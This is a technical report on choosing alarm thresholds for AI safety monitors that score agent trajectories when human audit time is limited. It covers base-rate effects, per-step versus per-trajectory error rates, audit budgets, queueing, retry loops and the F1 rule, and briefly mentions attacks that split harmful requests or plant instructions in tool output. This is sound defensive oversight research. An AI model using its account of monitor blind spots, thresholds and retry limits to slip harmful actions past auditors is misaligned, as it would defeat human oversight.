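# Setting alarm thresholds for AI safety monitors when human audits are limited

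## What a monitor's threshold decides

An AI safety monitor is a model or classifier that checks another AI system's work and gives each piece a suspicion score. Most of the systems it checks are agents, which are language models that call tools, read the results and act again in a loop until the task ends. The full record of one task is a trajectory. A busy deployment produces far more trajectories than people can read, so its operator picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every trajectory that scores at or above it. A human auditor then audits each flagged trajectory, examining it to decide whether the agent did something harmful. The number of audits the staff can carry out in a given period is the audit budget.

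A monitor's threshold determines how much harmful activity reaches a human auditor and how much of the auditor's time goes to harmless activity. Lowering the threshold increases both. Radar engineers, doctors and computer-security researchers faced the same trade-off decades ago, and most of the mathematics below comes from their work.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a typical current monitor. A language model is given the conversation up to a certain message and asked for a few sentences of reasoning, then a score from 1 to 10. For self-hosted models, the monitor averages five such scores. It repeats this as the trajectory grows and flags the trajectory at the first message whose score reaches the threshold. A trajectory is therefore flagged if and only if its highest score reaches the threshold, so that score can reasonably be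 treated as the score for the whole trajectory.

Some monitors give a verdict without a score. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors, asking each for a yes-or-no verdict on misbehaviour. The model and the prompt together set the threshold of such a monitor, so the operator can adjust it only by rewriting the prompt.

### Four counts and four rates

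Every trajectory is either harmful or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or lets it pass. That gives four counts: true positives (TP, harmful and flagged), false negatives (FN, harmful and missed), false positives (FP, harmless and flagged) and true negatives (TN, harmless and passed). The rates used in this report are ratios of these counts.

| Rate | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate (FPR) | share of harmless items that the monitor flags | FP / (FP + TN) |
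| Recall | share of harmful items that the monitor flags | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Prevalence | share of all items that are harmful | (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) |

Recall is also called sensitivity, detection rate or true-positive rate. Yang and colleagues report its complement, the miss rate. The false-positive rate (FPR) is also called the false-alarm rate. In medicine, precision is called the positive predictive value.

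In the table, the FPR is calculated only over harmless items and recall only over harmful ones, so neither changes when harmful items become rarer. Precision falls, because it is calculated over all flagged items, which come from both groups. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with 20 items and a classifier that has a recall of 60% and an FPR of 40%. With ten positives and ten negatives, the classifier flags six positives and four negatives, a precision of 60%. With five positives and fifteen negatives, it flags three positives and six negatives, and precision drops to 33%, although the classifier is no worse at telling the groups apart.

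### The running example

Suppose an AI company's agents produce 100,000 trajectories a day, of which 10 are harmful, and its staff can audit 500. Prevalence is then 1 in 10,000, and the audit budget covers 0.5% of the traffic. Suppose also that the monitor's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless trajectories and 3 for harmful ones. The scale is arbitrary, and only the gap of three standard deviations between the means matters.

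Write Φ(x) for the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. At threshold t, the two rates are

FPR = 1 − Φ(t)  and  recall = 1 − Φ(t − 3).

At t = 2.58, for instance, 0.5% of harmless scores lie above the threshold. The threshold is 0.42 standard deviations below the harmful mean, so 66% of harmful scores lie above it. These two percentages are the FPR and the recall, and each such pair is an operating point. Here are four operating points and what each means for a day's work.

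| Threshold | FPR | Recall | Harmful trajectories flagged per day | False flags per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 96% | 9.6 | 9,999 | 0.1% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 7.5 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 2.58 | 0.5% | 66% | 6.6 | 500 | 1.3% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% | 4.6 | 100 | 4.4% |

The threshold in the third row nearly matches the audit budget. It produces 507 flags, and raising it by less than a hundredth of a point reduces the total to 500. The threshold in the second row produces twice as many flags as the staff can examine.

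Each step down the table removes fewer false flags for every harmful trajectory lost. The step from 10% to 1% removes about 9,000 false flags a day and loses two harmful trajectories, or some 4,300 false flags for each one lost. The step from 1% to 0.5% removes about 590 per harmful trajectory lost, and the last step only 200.

Plotting recall against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from 0% on both rates, where the monitor flags nothing, to 100% on both, where it flags everything. A monitor that flags at random produces a straight diagonal between these points, while a good monitor's curve climbs steeply before it flattens. Choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the curve, and reaching a point above the curve requires a better monitor.

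Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The running example's AUC is 0.983, which is reasonably close to that of a good monitor today. Pramod and colleagues had a monitor read the whole conversation but judge only the agent's current action. Its AUC was 0.952 on attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts and 0.985 on attacks that plant instructions in a tool's output. With the FPR held to at most 10%, its recall was 94% on the first kind and over 99% on the second.

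The AUC doesn't help much in choosing a threshold, because it averages over the whole curve, including regions where the monitor would flag half of all harmless traffic, or 50,000 trajectories a day in the example. With 500 audits, only the leftmost 0.5% of the curve matters.

Real ROC curves are also less smooth than this one. A monitor that gives only a few distinct scores has only a few operating points, and if it gives its top score to a sizeable share of harmless trajectories, no threshold can bring the FPR below that share. Pramod and colleagues had this problem with a monitor that judged what the conversation was about. The lowest FPR it could reach on planted instructions was 63%.

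### How much evidence a score carries

A flag shows only that a score passed the threshold, while the score itself carries more information. The likelihood ratio measures it: how many times more probable a score is for a harmful item than for a harmless one. In the running example, dividing one bell curve by the other gives

likelihood ratio of score x = exp(−(x − 3)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(3x − 4.5).

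A score of 1.5, halfway between the two means, has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence either way. A score of 2.58 has a ratio of about 25, and a score of 3.09 has a ratio of about 118.

The likelihood ratio for a flag differs from the ratio for a single score. The monitor flags harmful items with a probability equal to recall and harmless items with a probability equal to the FPR, so the ratio for a flag is recall / FPR. At the 0.5% operating point this is 0.664 / 0.005, or about 133. It is much higher than the ratio of 25 for a score exactly at the threshold because it averages over everything above the threshold, including very high scores. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, say the medical literature has long confused the two, and give the example of a blood-sugar test for diabetes. A reading of exactly 98 mg/dL is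 2.7 times as likely in a diabetic as in a healthy person, whereas a reading of 98 or more is 12 times as likely. On the ROC curve, the ratio for a single score is the slope of the curve at that point, and the ratio for a flag is the slope of the straight line from the bottom-left corner to that point.

Bayes' theorem turns either ratio into a probability, most simply in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

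Before scoring, the odds that a trajectory in the example is harmful are 1 to 9,999. A flag at the 0.5% operating point multiplies these odds by 133, which gives the 1.3% precision in the table. For a trajectory that just reaches the threshold, the multiplier is 25, and the chance that it is harmful is about 1 in 400. The trajectories that an operator would stop flagging by raising the threshold slightly are therefore much less likely to be harmful than the average flagged trajectory. Any rule for deciding whether to do one more audit or one fewer has to use the lower probability.

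### Why almost every flag is false

A monitor with an AUC of 0.983 sounds accurate, and an FPR of 0.5% sounds low. It may be surprising, then, that nearly 99 flags in 100 are false. The reason is that 0.5% of a very large number of harmless trajectories is still far more than 66% of a very small number of harmful ones. Written out with the prevalence p,

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR).

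When p is 1 in 10,000, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless the FPR is tiny as well.

The classic statement of this for security monitoring is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the common habit of judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson introduces it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because among a million people the test flags 99 of the 100 who are sick and 9,999 who are healthy.

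Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that logs a million audit records a day. With ten records per event, that is 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. Even if the detector catches both intrusions, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of alarms are real. The rate must fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two thirds of alarms are real, and at that rate a more realistic recall of 70% lowers the share to 58%. Axelsson compared this requirement with published results and found that several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. He concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

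The same conclusion holds in the running example, which has the same daily volume and five times as many harmful cases. Better recall would hardly raise precision, because a monitor that caught all ten harmful trajectories at an FPR of 0.5% would still have a precision of only 2%. Raising the threshold does raise precision, but the monitor then misses more harmful trajectories. For half of all flags to be correct, the threshold has to be about 4.25, where the monitor produces roughly one true and one false flag a day and misses the other nine harmful trajectories.

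Axelsson also points out that a monitor is almost always right when it raises no flag, because almost everything is harmless. At the 0.5% operating point, about 1 in 30,000 unflagged trajectories is harmful, which is still about a third of the 1 in 10,000 rate among all trajectories.

Test results can hide all this, because a benchmark's builders choose how many harmful cases to include. AutoMonitor-Bench pairs each of its 1,505 cases of misbehaviour with a harmless counterpart. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can foresee an unethical act from the steps that lead up to it, also uses pairs. In the main set of split-up requests that Pramod and colleagues use, 582 of 1,165 trajectories are harmful. A recall of 94% at an FPR of 10% gives a precision of about 90% on that set, but less than 0.1% at the running example's prevalence. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues leave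 out scores that depend on precision and report recall under a cap on the FPR.

In a real deployment, prevalence is also the figure the operator knows least about. Axelsson called his estimates subjective, and the ten harmful trajectories a day in the running example are an assumption too. Precision at the 0.5% operating point would be about 12% if the true number were 100 and about 0.13% if it were one. The FPR and recall would not change.

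### Choosing a point on the curve

At a precision of 1.3%, auditors examine about 76 trajectories for each harmful one. The monitor may still be worth using, depending on what an audit costs and how much harm a missed trajectory can do. The operator must choose one threshold using a ROC curve, a rough estimate of prevalence and a budget of 500 audits a day. Four rules for choosing it are in common use, and they do not all give the same threshold on the running example.

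The F1 rule takes the threshold that maximizes the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The expected-cost rule assigns a weight to each missed harmful trajectory and each false flag, and takes the threshold with the lowest expected total. The Neyman-Pearson rule caps one kind of error, here the false-positive rate (FPR), and minimizes the other within that cap. *Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020) discusses it alongside the expected-cost rule. The last rule, recall at a fixed FPR, sets the threshold to give a conventional FPR, such as 1% or 10%, and compares monitors by their recall at that rate.

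## Working out what a flag costs and how many can be audited

All four rules need inputs that a ROC curve does not supply. The operator has to decide what counts as one item, work out how many items its auditors can examine, and estimate how bad each kind of error is. A mistake in defining an item can make the number of flags wrong by a factor of 60.

### Steps and trajectories

Suppose a monitor scores each step of a trajectory separately and wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps. If the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless trajectory of 100 steps has no steps flagged is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the monitor flags the other 63% of harmless trajectories. In the running example, an operator who mistook the 1% for a per-trajectory rate would expect 1,000 false flags a day and get about 63,000.

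If a harmless trajectory has n steps and the monitor flags each with probability q, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the chance of at least one false flag as 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ when errors are independent. A 5% rate per step becomes 40% per trajectory over ten steps and 64% over twenty. Without independence, the rate per trajectory can be as low as q, if all the false flags fall on the same few trajectories, or as high as nq, if no trajectory gets more than one. Real monitors probably fall below the independent figure, because a harmless task that looks odd at one step tends to look odd at the next. The operator can't calculate how far below from the rate per step, and so has to measure false flags on whole trajectories.

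Some researchers already measure false positives per trajectory. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts a harmless trajectory as a false positive if any of its steps triggers an intervention, and *E-valuator* (2025) sets its threshold using the highest score in each trajectory. The running example also measures false positives per trajectory. An operator who has only a rate per step, q, can multiply it by the number of steps, n, to get an upper limit on the rate per trajectory. To guarantee an FPR of at most 0.5% on trajectories of 100 steps using this limit, the rate per step must be at most 0.005%.

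Longer trajectories are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it flags about 10% of harmless ten-step trajectories and over 99% of harmless 500-step ones. A single per-step threshold therefore sends auditors mostly long tasks, whether or not long tasks are more dangerous.

Computer security faced this problem earlier. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh criticised a large US government evaluation for counting errors per network session regardless of what the detector examined. He argued that the right unit is the information a detector uses to make each decision. That unit is the packet for a detector that looks for patterns inside single packets and the session for one that follows an exchange from start to finish, so an error rate per packet can't be compared with an error rate per session.

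An audit budget should be measured in cases the auditor opens. Three flags in one trajectory use one audit if the auditor receives them together, and three if they arrive as separate cases.

### From reviewer hours to an audit budget

The basic calculation is simple:

audit budget = number of auditors × hours each works / hours per audit.

The time per audit is the hardest part to estimate. Published figures mostly come from researchers who hired or trained people to look for mistakes in agents' work, which is a slightly different job from looking for harm. In *AgentHop* (2026), auditors checked question-and-answer samples using notes prepared by a language model. Reviewers for *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) searched the trajectories of industrial agents for fabricated information, while those for *TRAIL* (2025) labelled errors step by step. The most exhaustive check was in *Why Your Deep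 Research Agent Fails?* (2026), where annotators judged about 440 actions and claims per trajectory. The last column below is calculated for an auditor who spends six hours a day on audits.

| Source | Average time per item | Auditors needed for 500 items a day |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentHop* | 97 seconds | 2–3 |
| *Beyond Final Answers* | 8–12 minutes | 11–17 |
| *TRAIL*, first reading only | 30–40 minutes | 42–56 |
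| *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* | 75–150 minutes | 104–208 |

Four rounds of verification raised the total time in *TRAIL* to about two hours per trajectory, so second opinions add a lot of time. Reading takes up much of it. The failed trajectories in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens, which is perhaps 50,000 words, or over three hours at an ordinary reading speed. In that study, a language model first picked out suspicious passages, which annotators then verified. An auditor who spends ten minutes on a trajectory of that length is relying on similar help, and may miss harm that a full reading would reveal.

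Suppose an audit in the running example takes ten minutes. Fourteen auditors working six hours a day can then do 504 audits, so the daily budget might be set at 500.

The time per audit has to be the mean rather than the median, because a few long audits can use up much of the day. In *AgentHop* the median was 88 seconds and the mean was 97, excluding 187 reviews of over five minutes that the researchers treated as breaks. In safety work, the longest audits are likely to be those that find something. If confirming and documenting a harmful trajectory takes three hours, the six or so that the monitor catches each day use about 19 of the 84 available hours, and the budget falls from 500 flags to about 400. For this reason, McHugh suggested measuring workload in operator hours, weighting real and false alarms by the effort each takes.

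### Daily caps, bursts and queues

A budget of 500 audits a day can mean an average or a hard cap, and the two call for different thresholds. A threshold that produces 500 flags a day on average will exceed 500 on roughly half of all days. Even if trajectories are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 22, so the operator must aim for an average of about 450 to stay within 500 on 99 days in 100. This lowers recall only from 66% to 65%.

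Real traffic is likely to be burstier, because a changed tool or a new customer with unusual tasks can push hundreds of harmless trajectories over the threshold on the same day. If the standard deviation of the daily flag count were 100, staying within the cap on 99 days in 100 would require an average of about 270 flags a day, and recall would fall to 58%. The operator could instead rank each day's trajectories and audit the top 500. That uses all the staff's time and never exceeds the cap, but the operator has to wait for the day's scores before choosing what to audit, and a trajectory that would be audited on a quiet day may be skipped on a busy one.

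If flags can wait overnight, the cap is softer, but the average still has to stay below what the staff can handle. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to human review of AI output. Treating the review team as a single server, and assuming that items arrive at random, they give

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average time the team takes per item.

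Here ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. A team that completes 500 audits in six hours averages one every 43 seconds. With c = 1, the average wait is about 3 minutes at 400 flags a day, 6 minutes at 450 and 71 minutes at 495. At 500 the queue grows without limit. Uneven arrivals make these waits longer, and a flag raised at midnight also waits until the office opens.

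An operator could let the threshold depend on the backlog. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues study a language model that can pass questions to human experts. Reviews, waiting questions and wrong answers each have a cost. They prove that the best policy passes a question on only when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting it causes. Since the extra waiting depends on the backlog, so does the threshold, and when the queue is full the system cannot pass on any questions. Bartolucci and Vivo likewise find that overloaded reviewers do best to check only riskier items.

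Raising the threshold when flags suddenly increase can be risky for a safety monitor, because the increase may come from a real incident rather than a harmless change in traffic. If incidents tend to come in clusters, keeping some auditors in reserve is probably safer.

### A fixed share of traffic

Researchers in AI control study how to use AI systems safely even if those systems might work against their operators. They usually fix the share of traffic that may be audited, without considering staff numbers, and score a monitor by how much harmful activity it catches within that share. The field's founding paper, *AI Control* (Greenblatt and colleagues, 2024), set the share at 2%, as Pramod and colleagues note.

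In the running example, 2% means 2,000 audits a day. The monitor would catch 83% of harmful trajectories instead of 66%, and the company would need about 56 auditors instead of 14. With this convention, people can compare monitors without agreeing on wages or team size. An operator can't use it alone to decide whether 2% is affordable, since that depends on traffic volume.

McHugh shows how to calculate the maximum FPR from the number of alerts staff can handle. If a detector makes a million decisions a day, staff can handle 100 alerts, and up to five of those are real, the FPR can be at most 95 in a million, or 0.0095%. If traffic grows but the staff does not, the maximum FPR falls in proportion. If the company in the running example doubled its traffic to 200,000 trajectories a day with the same monitor, prevalence and 500 audits, recall would drop from 66% to 57%.

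### Limiting all flags or only false ones

A 2% audit budget is, strictly speaking, a limit on all flags. Pramod and colleagues limit the FPR instead, so their budget applies only to harmless traffic. Their reason is practical: an operator can set the threshold from the scores of harmless trajectories alone, without knowing how common harm is. They add that the two limits coincide in deployment, because misuse is rare and nearly all flags are false. With prevalence p,

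share of all traffic flagged = (1 − p) × FPR + p × recall.

When p is 1 in 10,000, the last term cannot exceed 0.01% of traffic, even if the monitor catches every harmful trajectory. At higher prevalence, it can use up most of the audit budget. The table keeps the running example's 100,000 trajectories and varies how many are harmful. When at most 0.5% of harmless trajectories may be flagged, recall is 66% in every row.

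| Harmful trajectories per day | Total flags at an FPR of 0.5% | Recall if total flags are limited to 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 507 | 66% |
| 100 | 566 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 1,159 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 7,093 | 5% |

The limit on harmless flags and the limit on total flags differ noticeably once true flags take up an appreciable part of the audit budget. With 100 harmful trajectories a day, a threshold set by the limit on harmless flags produces 13% more flags than auditors can examine, which an operator might manage. With 1,000, it produces more than twice as many as they can examine. Most of those flags are correct, so raising the threshold to fit the budget would mean ignoring a lot of real harm, and hiring more auditors may be better.

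Prevalence could reach such levels during a wave of attacks, or if the operator monitored only accounts already under suspicion. It is higher still in many test sets. If half the cases are harmful and only 2% of all cases can be flagged, even a perfect monitor can catch at most 4% of the harmful ones. Evaluators who use such sets therefore have to limit flags on harmless cases instead. An operator can set a threshold the same way, but should then check that staff have time to audit all the flags.

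### What each error costs

A false flag takes up an auditor's time. If an hour of that time costs $60, a ten-minute audit costs $10. In the running example, auditors do 76 audits for every harmful trajectory that reaches them, which costs about $760. This excludes the cost of running the monitor, which is the same at any threshold because the operator pays it for every trajectory, flagged or not.

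If the system pauses a flagged task until someone has examined it, a false flag also makes the user wait through the queue and the audit. Blocking the task outright is worse for the user. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports the effect of guardrails, which are monitors that can block an agent's actions. The agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks without a guardrail, 50.7% with one that wrongly intervened in 18.1% of those tasks, and 45.2% with one that wrongly intervened in 26.8%. Both guardrail results are almost exactly 61.9% multiplied by the share of tasks left alone, so the wrongly blocked tasks were lost, and they would have been about as likely to succeed as the others.

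The loss of privacy is harder to measure. In each audit, a person reads an exchange that may be private and is nearly always harmless. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal information. Their work was meant to improve OpenAI's models, but a safety audit exposes the same kind of material.

A flag can also have worse consequences for a user than a lost task. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for that number, so it is hard to say how often a flagged conversation leads to a police referral. Even so, a mistaken referral would be far worse than spending ten minutes on an audit.

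Some flags are hard to classify as correct or mistaken. Pramod and colleagues found that most of their monitors flagged 28–48% of trajectories in which the agent refused a harmful request. They count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. An operator looking for malicious users might count them as successes, and should decide how to count them before estimating any costs.

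How bad a miss is depends on how much harm an audit could still have prevented. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harm from 0, for a reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company, such as leaking all of its source code. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7. An audit the next morning may be soon enough to restore a deleted file if a backup exists. An audit cannot undo a data leak, but it may prevent a second one.

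For irreversible actions, the monitor has to intervene before the agent acts, so each false flag causes a delay. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews actions after they happen, though SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that lower latency could eventually allow earlier checks. An operator can also set a lower threshold for irreversible actions than for others, since a single threshold gives a missed leak the same weight as an overwritten scratch file.

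### Flags that trigger a retry

A flag can go back to the agent instead of to a person. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the guardrail checks each tool call before it runs and returns a reason if it finds a fault, such as a missing parameter. The agent then revises its plan and tries again, and the system alerts a human only when the agent has used up its retries. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works similarly. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a false positive usually causes one retry, and a human steps in after three consecutive denials or 20 in total.

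Having the agent retry a task costs much less than an audit, so the threshold for triggering a retry can be much lower. At a threshold of 1.28, the monitor in the running example catches 96% of harmful trajectories and raises 9,999 false flags a day. Auditing those flags would cost about $100,000 and take nearly 1,700 hours. Retrying the tasks instead, at ten cents of computing each, would cost about $1,000 and take no auditor time.

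Some of these flags still reach auditors. Suppose the system alerts an auditor after three flags in a row. If the monitor's errors were independent from one attempt to the next, 0.1% of harmless trajectories would be flagged all three times, or 100 a day, well within the budget. But a harmless task that looked suspicious the first time will often look suspicious again. In the worst case, the monitor flags the same tasks every time and all 9,999 reach the auditors. The operator therefore needs to measure how many trajectories are flagged on all three attempts before relying on the lower threshold.

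Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If the monitor has a 96% chance of catching each attempt, independent of the others, it has an 88% chance of catching three in a row. Limiting retries reduces this risk but sends more harmless tasks to the auditors.

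## Choosing by F1 score

The F1 rule picks the threshold with the highest F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 runs from 0 to 1. Because it is a harmonic mean, it stays close to the smaller of precision and recall, so a monitor must do well on both to score well. Flagging all 100,000 trajectories in the running example gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 0.01%. The ordinary average of the two is about 0.5, but F1 is 0.0002.

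The F1 score comes from research on search engines. Christen, Hand and Kirielle trace it in *A Review of the F-Measure* (2023) to Van Rijsbergen's 1979 book on finding relevant documents. It got its name at a 1992 conference on extracting information from text, apparently because someone confused it with a different function in the book, called F. The formula ignores true negatives, which suits search engines because their users don't care how many irrelevant documents were left out.

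The same feature made F1 a default wherever one class is rare. Accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, is nearly useless in those cases. In the running example, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate but has an F1 of 0. Accuracy and F1 also diverge in tests of guard models, which are classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe. In *StepGuard* (2026), the guard model Qwen3Guard had an average accuracy of 55% but an average F1 of only 0.19 across three sets of agent trajectories.

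### The best cutoff is half the best F1

Suppose a monitor's scores are calibrated probabilities, so that 30% of the trajectories it scores at 0.3 are harmful. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that the cutoff with the best F1 is then half that F1. If the best achievable F1 is 0.8, the monitor should flag every trajectory with at least a 40% chance of being harmful.

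To see why, consider what one more flag does to the score. The denominator 2TP + FP + FN is the number of harmful items plus the number of flags, so

F1 = 2TP / (harmful items + flags).

Flagging one more item, which has probability s of being harmful, adds an average of 2s to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. F1 rises if 2s is larger than its current value, or s > F1/2. An operator who flags items from most to least suspicious should therefore stop when s falls to half the F1 reached so far.

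Since F1 can't exceed 1, the cutoff can't exceed 50%. The cutoff also depends on the other items in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% chance of being positive, which the rule flags if it is the most suspicious item in the batch. In a large batch where every other item has a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the cutoff about 1/3, so the rule doesn't flag the 10% item.

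If a monitor is useless and gives every trajectory the same score, maximizing F1 means flagging all of them. Each trajectory's probability of being harmful equals the prevalence p. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), and the cutoff is half of that, p/(1 + p). This is slightly less than p, so every trajectory passes. Lipton and colleagues saw this happen with software that tagged biomedical articles with terms from a list of 26,853. When they maximized F1 separately for each term, the software attached several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. An operator who tunes a separate threshold for each rare kind of harm could run into the same problem.

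With limited data, the rule can also lead to the opposite mistake, flagging too few items. Lipton and colleagues simulated a useless classifier and chose the threshold with the best F1 on a million labelled items. When positives were rare, the chosen threshold tended to flag only a small fraction of items, although flagging everything was still correct in theory. A few positives that rank near the top by luck can produce a high F1. In *Optimizing F-Measures*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012) derived error bounds that also suggest rarer classes need more data.

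### One monitor, two very different thresholds

F1 depends on prevalence because precision does. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), for example, one detector's precision averaged 96% on two pools of data where at least 82% of items were positive, but was only 18% on a third pool where about 10% were. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) makes the effect on F1 explicit with a formula that can be written as

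F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall + FPR × (1 − p)/p).

The ratio (1 − p)/p is 1 on a balanced test set but 9,999 in the running example, so the same FPR lowers the F1 score far more in the example.

Suppose first that the operator tunes the threshold on a balanced test set. The best F1 is 0.93, which makes the cutoff 47%, or odds of 0.875. The odds before scoring are even, so a score at the threshold has a likelihood ratio of 0.875. Solving exp(3x − 4.5) = 0.875 gives a threshold of about 1.46, where recall is 94% and the FPR is 7.3%.

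In deployment, that threshold produces about 7,300 false flags a day, but the 14 auditors can examine only 500. Examining every flag would take about 200 auditors. If the 14 examined flags in order of arrival, they would get through 7% of them and reach an average of 0.6 harmful trajectories a day. With a threshold of 2.58, they would reach 6.6 a day.

If the operator instead uses the true prevalence, the best F1 falls to 0.22 and the cutoff to 11%. Because harm is so rare, a trajectory needs a likelihood ratio of over 1,200 to reach even that probability, and the threshold rises to about 3.87. The monitor then flags about 7 trajectories a day, 2 of them harmful. It misses the other 8 harmful trajectories, while about 493 audits go unused. A trajectory just below the threshold has a 1 in 9 chance of being harmful, and most operators with idle auditors would surely want to audit it. The threshold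 that fills the audit budget catches more than three times as many harmful trajectories, but its F1 is only 0.026.

The table shows the threshold that the F1 rule gives for the same monitor on test sets with different shares of harmful items. The last two columns apply each threshold to the running example.

| Harmful share of test set | Best threshold | F1 on test set | False flags per day | Harmful trajectories flagged per day |
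|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.46 | 0.93 | 7,300 | 9.4 |
| 17% | 1.94 | 0.86 | 2,600 | 8.5 |
| 1% | 2.77 | 0.63 | 280 | 5.9 |
| 0.1% | 3.35 | 0.41 | 40 | 3.6 |
| 0.01% | 3.87 | 0.22 | 5 | 1.9 |

Choosing the threshold by F1 score on a test set with 2% harmful items would give about 490 flags a day, which is close to the audit budget only by coincidence.

Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, explain why the threshold climbs so high. Their analysis implies that, at a given prevalence, F1 ranks operating points in the same order as

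recall / (FPR + p/(1 − p)).

When the prevalence p is tiny, this is almost recall / FPR, the likelihood ratio of a flag, and ranking by that ratio is the same as ranking by precision. Recall has little separate effect until the FPR is about as small as the prevalence. Prevalence here is 0.01%, and a threshold of 3.87 gives an FPR of 0.005%, which is low enough for recall to matter.

*Steering LLMs?* recalculates F1 at any chosen prevalence from the recall and FPR measured on an ordinary test set, so the operator doesn't need a test set with realistic prevalence. The operator still has to guess the prevalence, and the guess affects the choice of threshold. If 100 trajectories a day were harmful instead of 10, the threshold with the highest F1 would be 3.35 instead of 3.87. Even with a correct guess, choosing by F1 leads to the threshold that wastes nearly all the audits.

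### Weights that nobody chose

F1 contains no costs, but choosing a threshold by F1 still means trading misses against false flags at some rate. That rate can be calculated. If there are H harmful items, TP = H − FN, and rearranging the formula shows that F1 is at least F exactly when

(1 − F/2) × FN + (F/2) × FP ≤ H × (1 − F).

All combinations of misses and false flags that give the same F1 score lie on a straight line. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, call measures with this property pseudo-linear. They prove that the classifier with the highest F1 score, F\*, also minimizes a weighted total of errors in which each miss has a weight of 1 − F\*/2 and each false flag has a weight of F\*/2. A classifier with a lower total would have an F1 score above F\*, which is impossible.

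At the running example's true prevalence, F\* is 0.22, so the weights are 0.89 for a miss and 0.11 for a false flag. A miss therefore counts eight times as much as a false flag. If a false flag costs $10, choosing by F1 score amounts to treating a missed harmful trajectory as a loss of about $80. On the balanced test set, the weights are 0.53 and 0.47, so a miss counts only slightly more than a false flag.

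The weights also change with the quality of the monitor. If a better monitor separated the two means by four standard deviations instead of three, F\* would rise to 0.55 at the same prevalence, and a miss would count only 2.6 times as much as a false flag, even though it would do the same harm as before. Christen and colleagues similarly object that F1 can be rewritten as a weighted average of precision and recall whose weights depend on the classifier's own results. They compare this to measuring with an elastic ruler.

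Since F\* isn't known in advance, Puthiya Parambath and colleagues train classifiers with a range of weights and keep the one with the best F1. This works if the operator wants to maximize F1. An operator with even a rough idea of the real costs would do better to use them directly, as the expected-cost rule does.

### F1 in research on guard models

Pramod and colleagues reject F1 for monitors because misuse is much more common in benchmarks than in deployment, but they note that papers on guard models usually report accuracy or F1 on single prompts and responses.

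Several papers from 2026 still use F1 scores. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports an average of F1 scores and calls this the standard protocol, citing an earlier guard model, WildGuard. *RealGuard* (2026) averages F1 over benchmarks, weighting each by its size, and *StepGuard* uses F1 alongside accuracy for both whole trajectories and single steps.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) compares its guard with 17 others on six English test sets, in which between 17% and 57% of responses are harmful. The guard has the highest average F1, 0.836, but it wrongly flags 912 of roughly 6,400 safe responses, or 14%. At that FPR, the running example would produce about 14,000 false flags a day. Ordinary traffic would probably trigger fewer, because two of the test sets consist largely of safe answers to harmful-sounding prompts. The guard is also meant to stop a response as the model writes it,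 so its flags need not go to a human.

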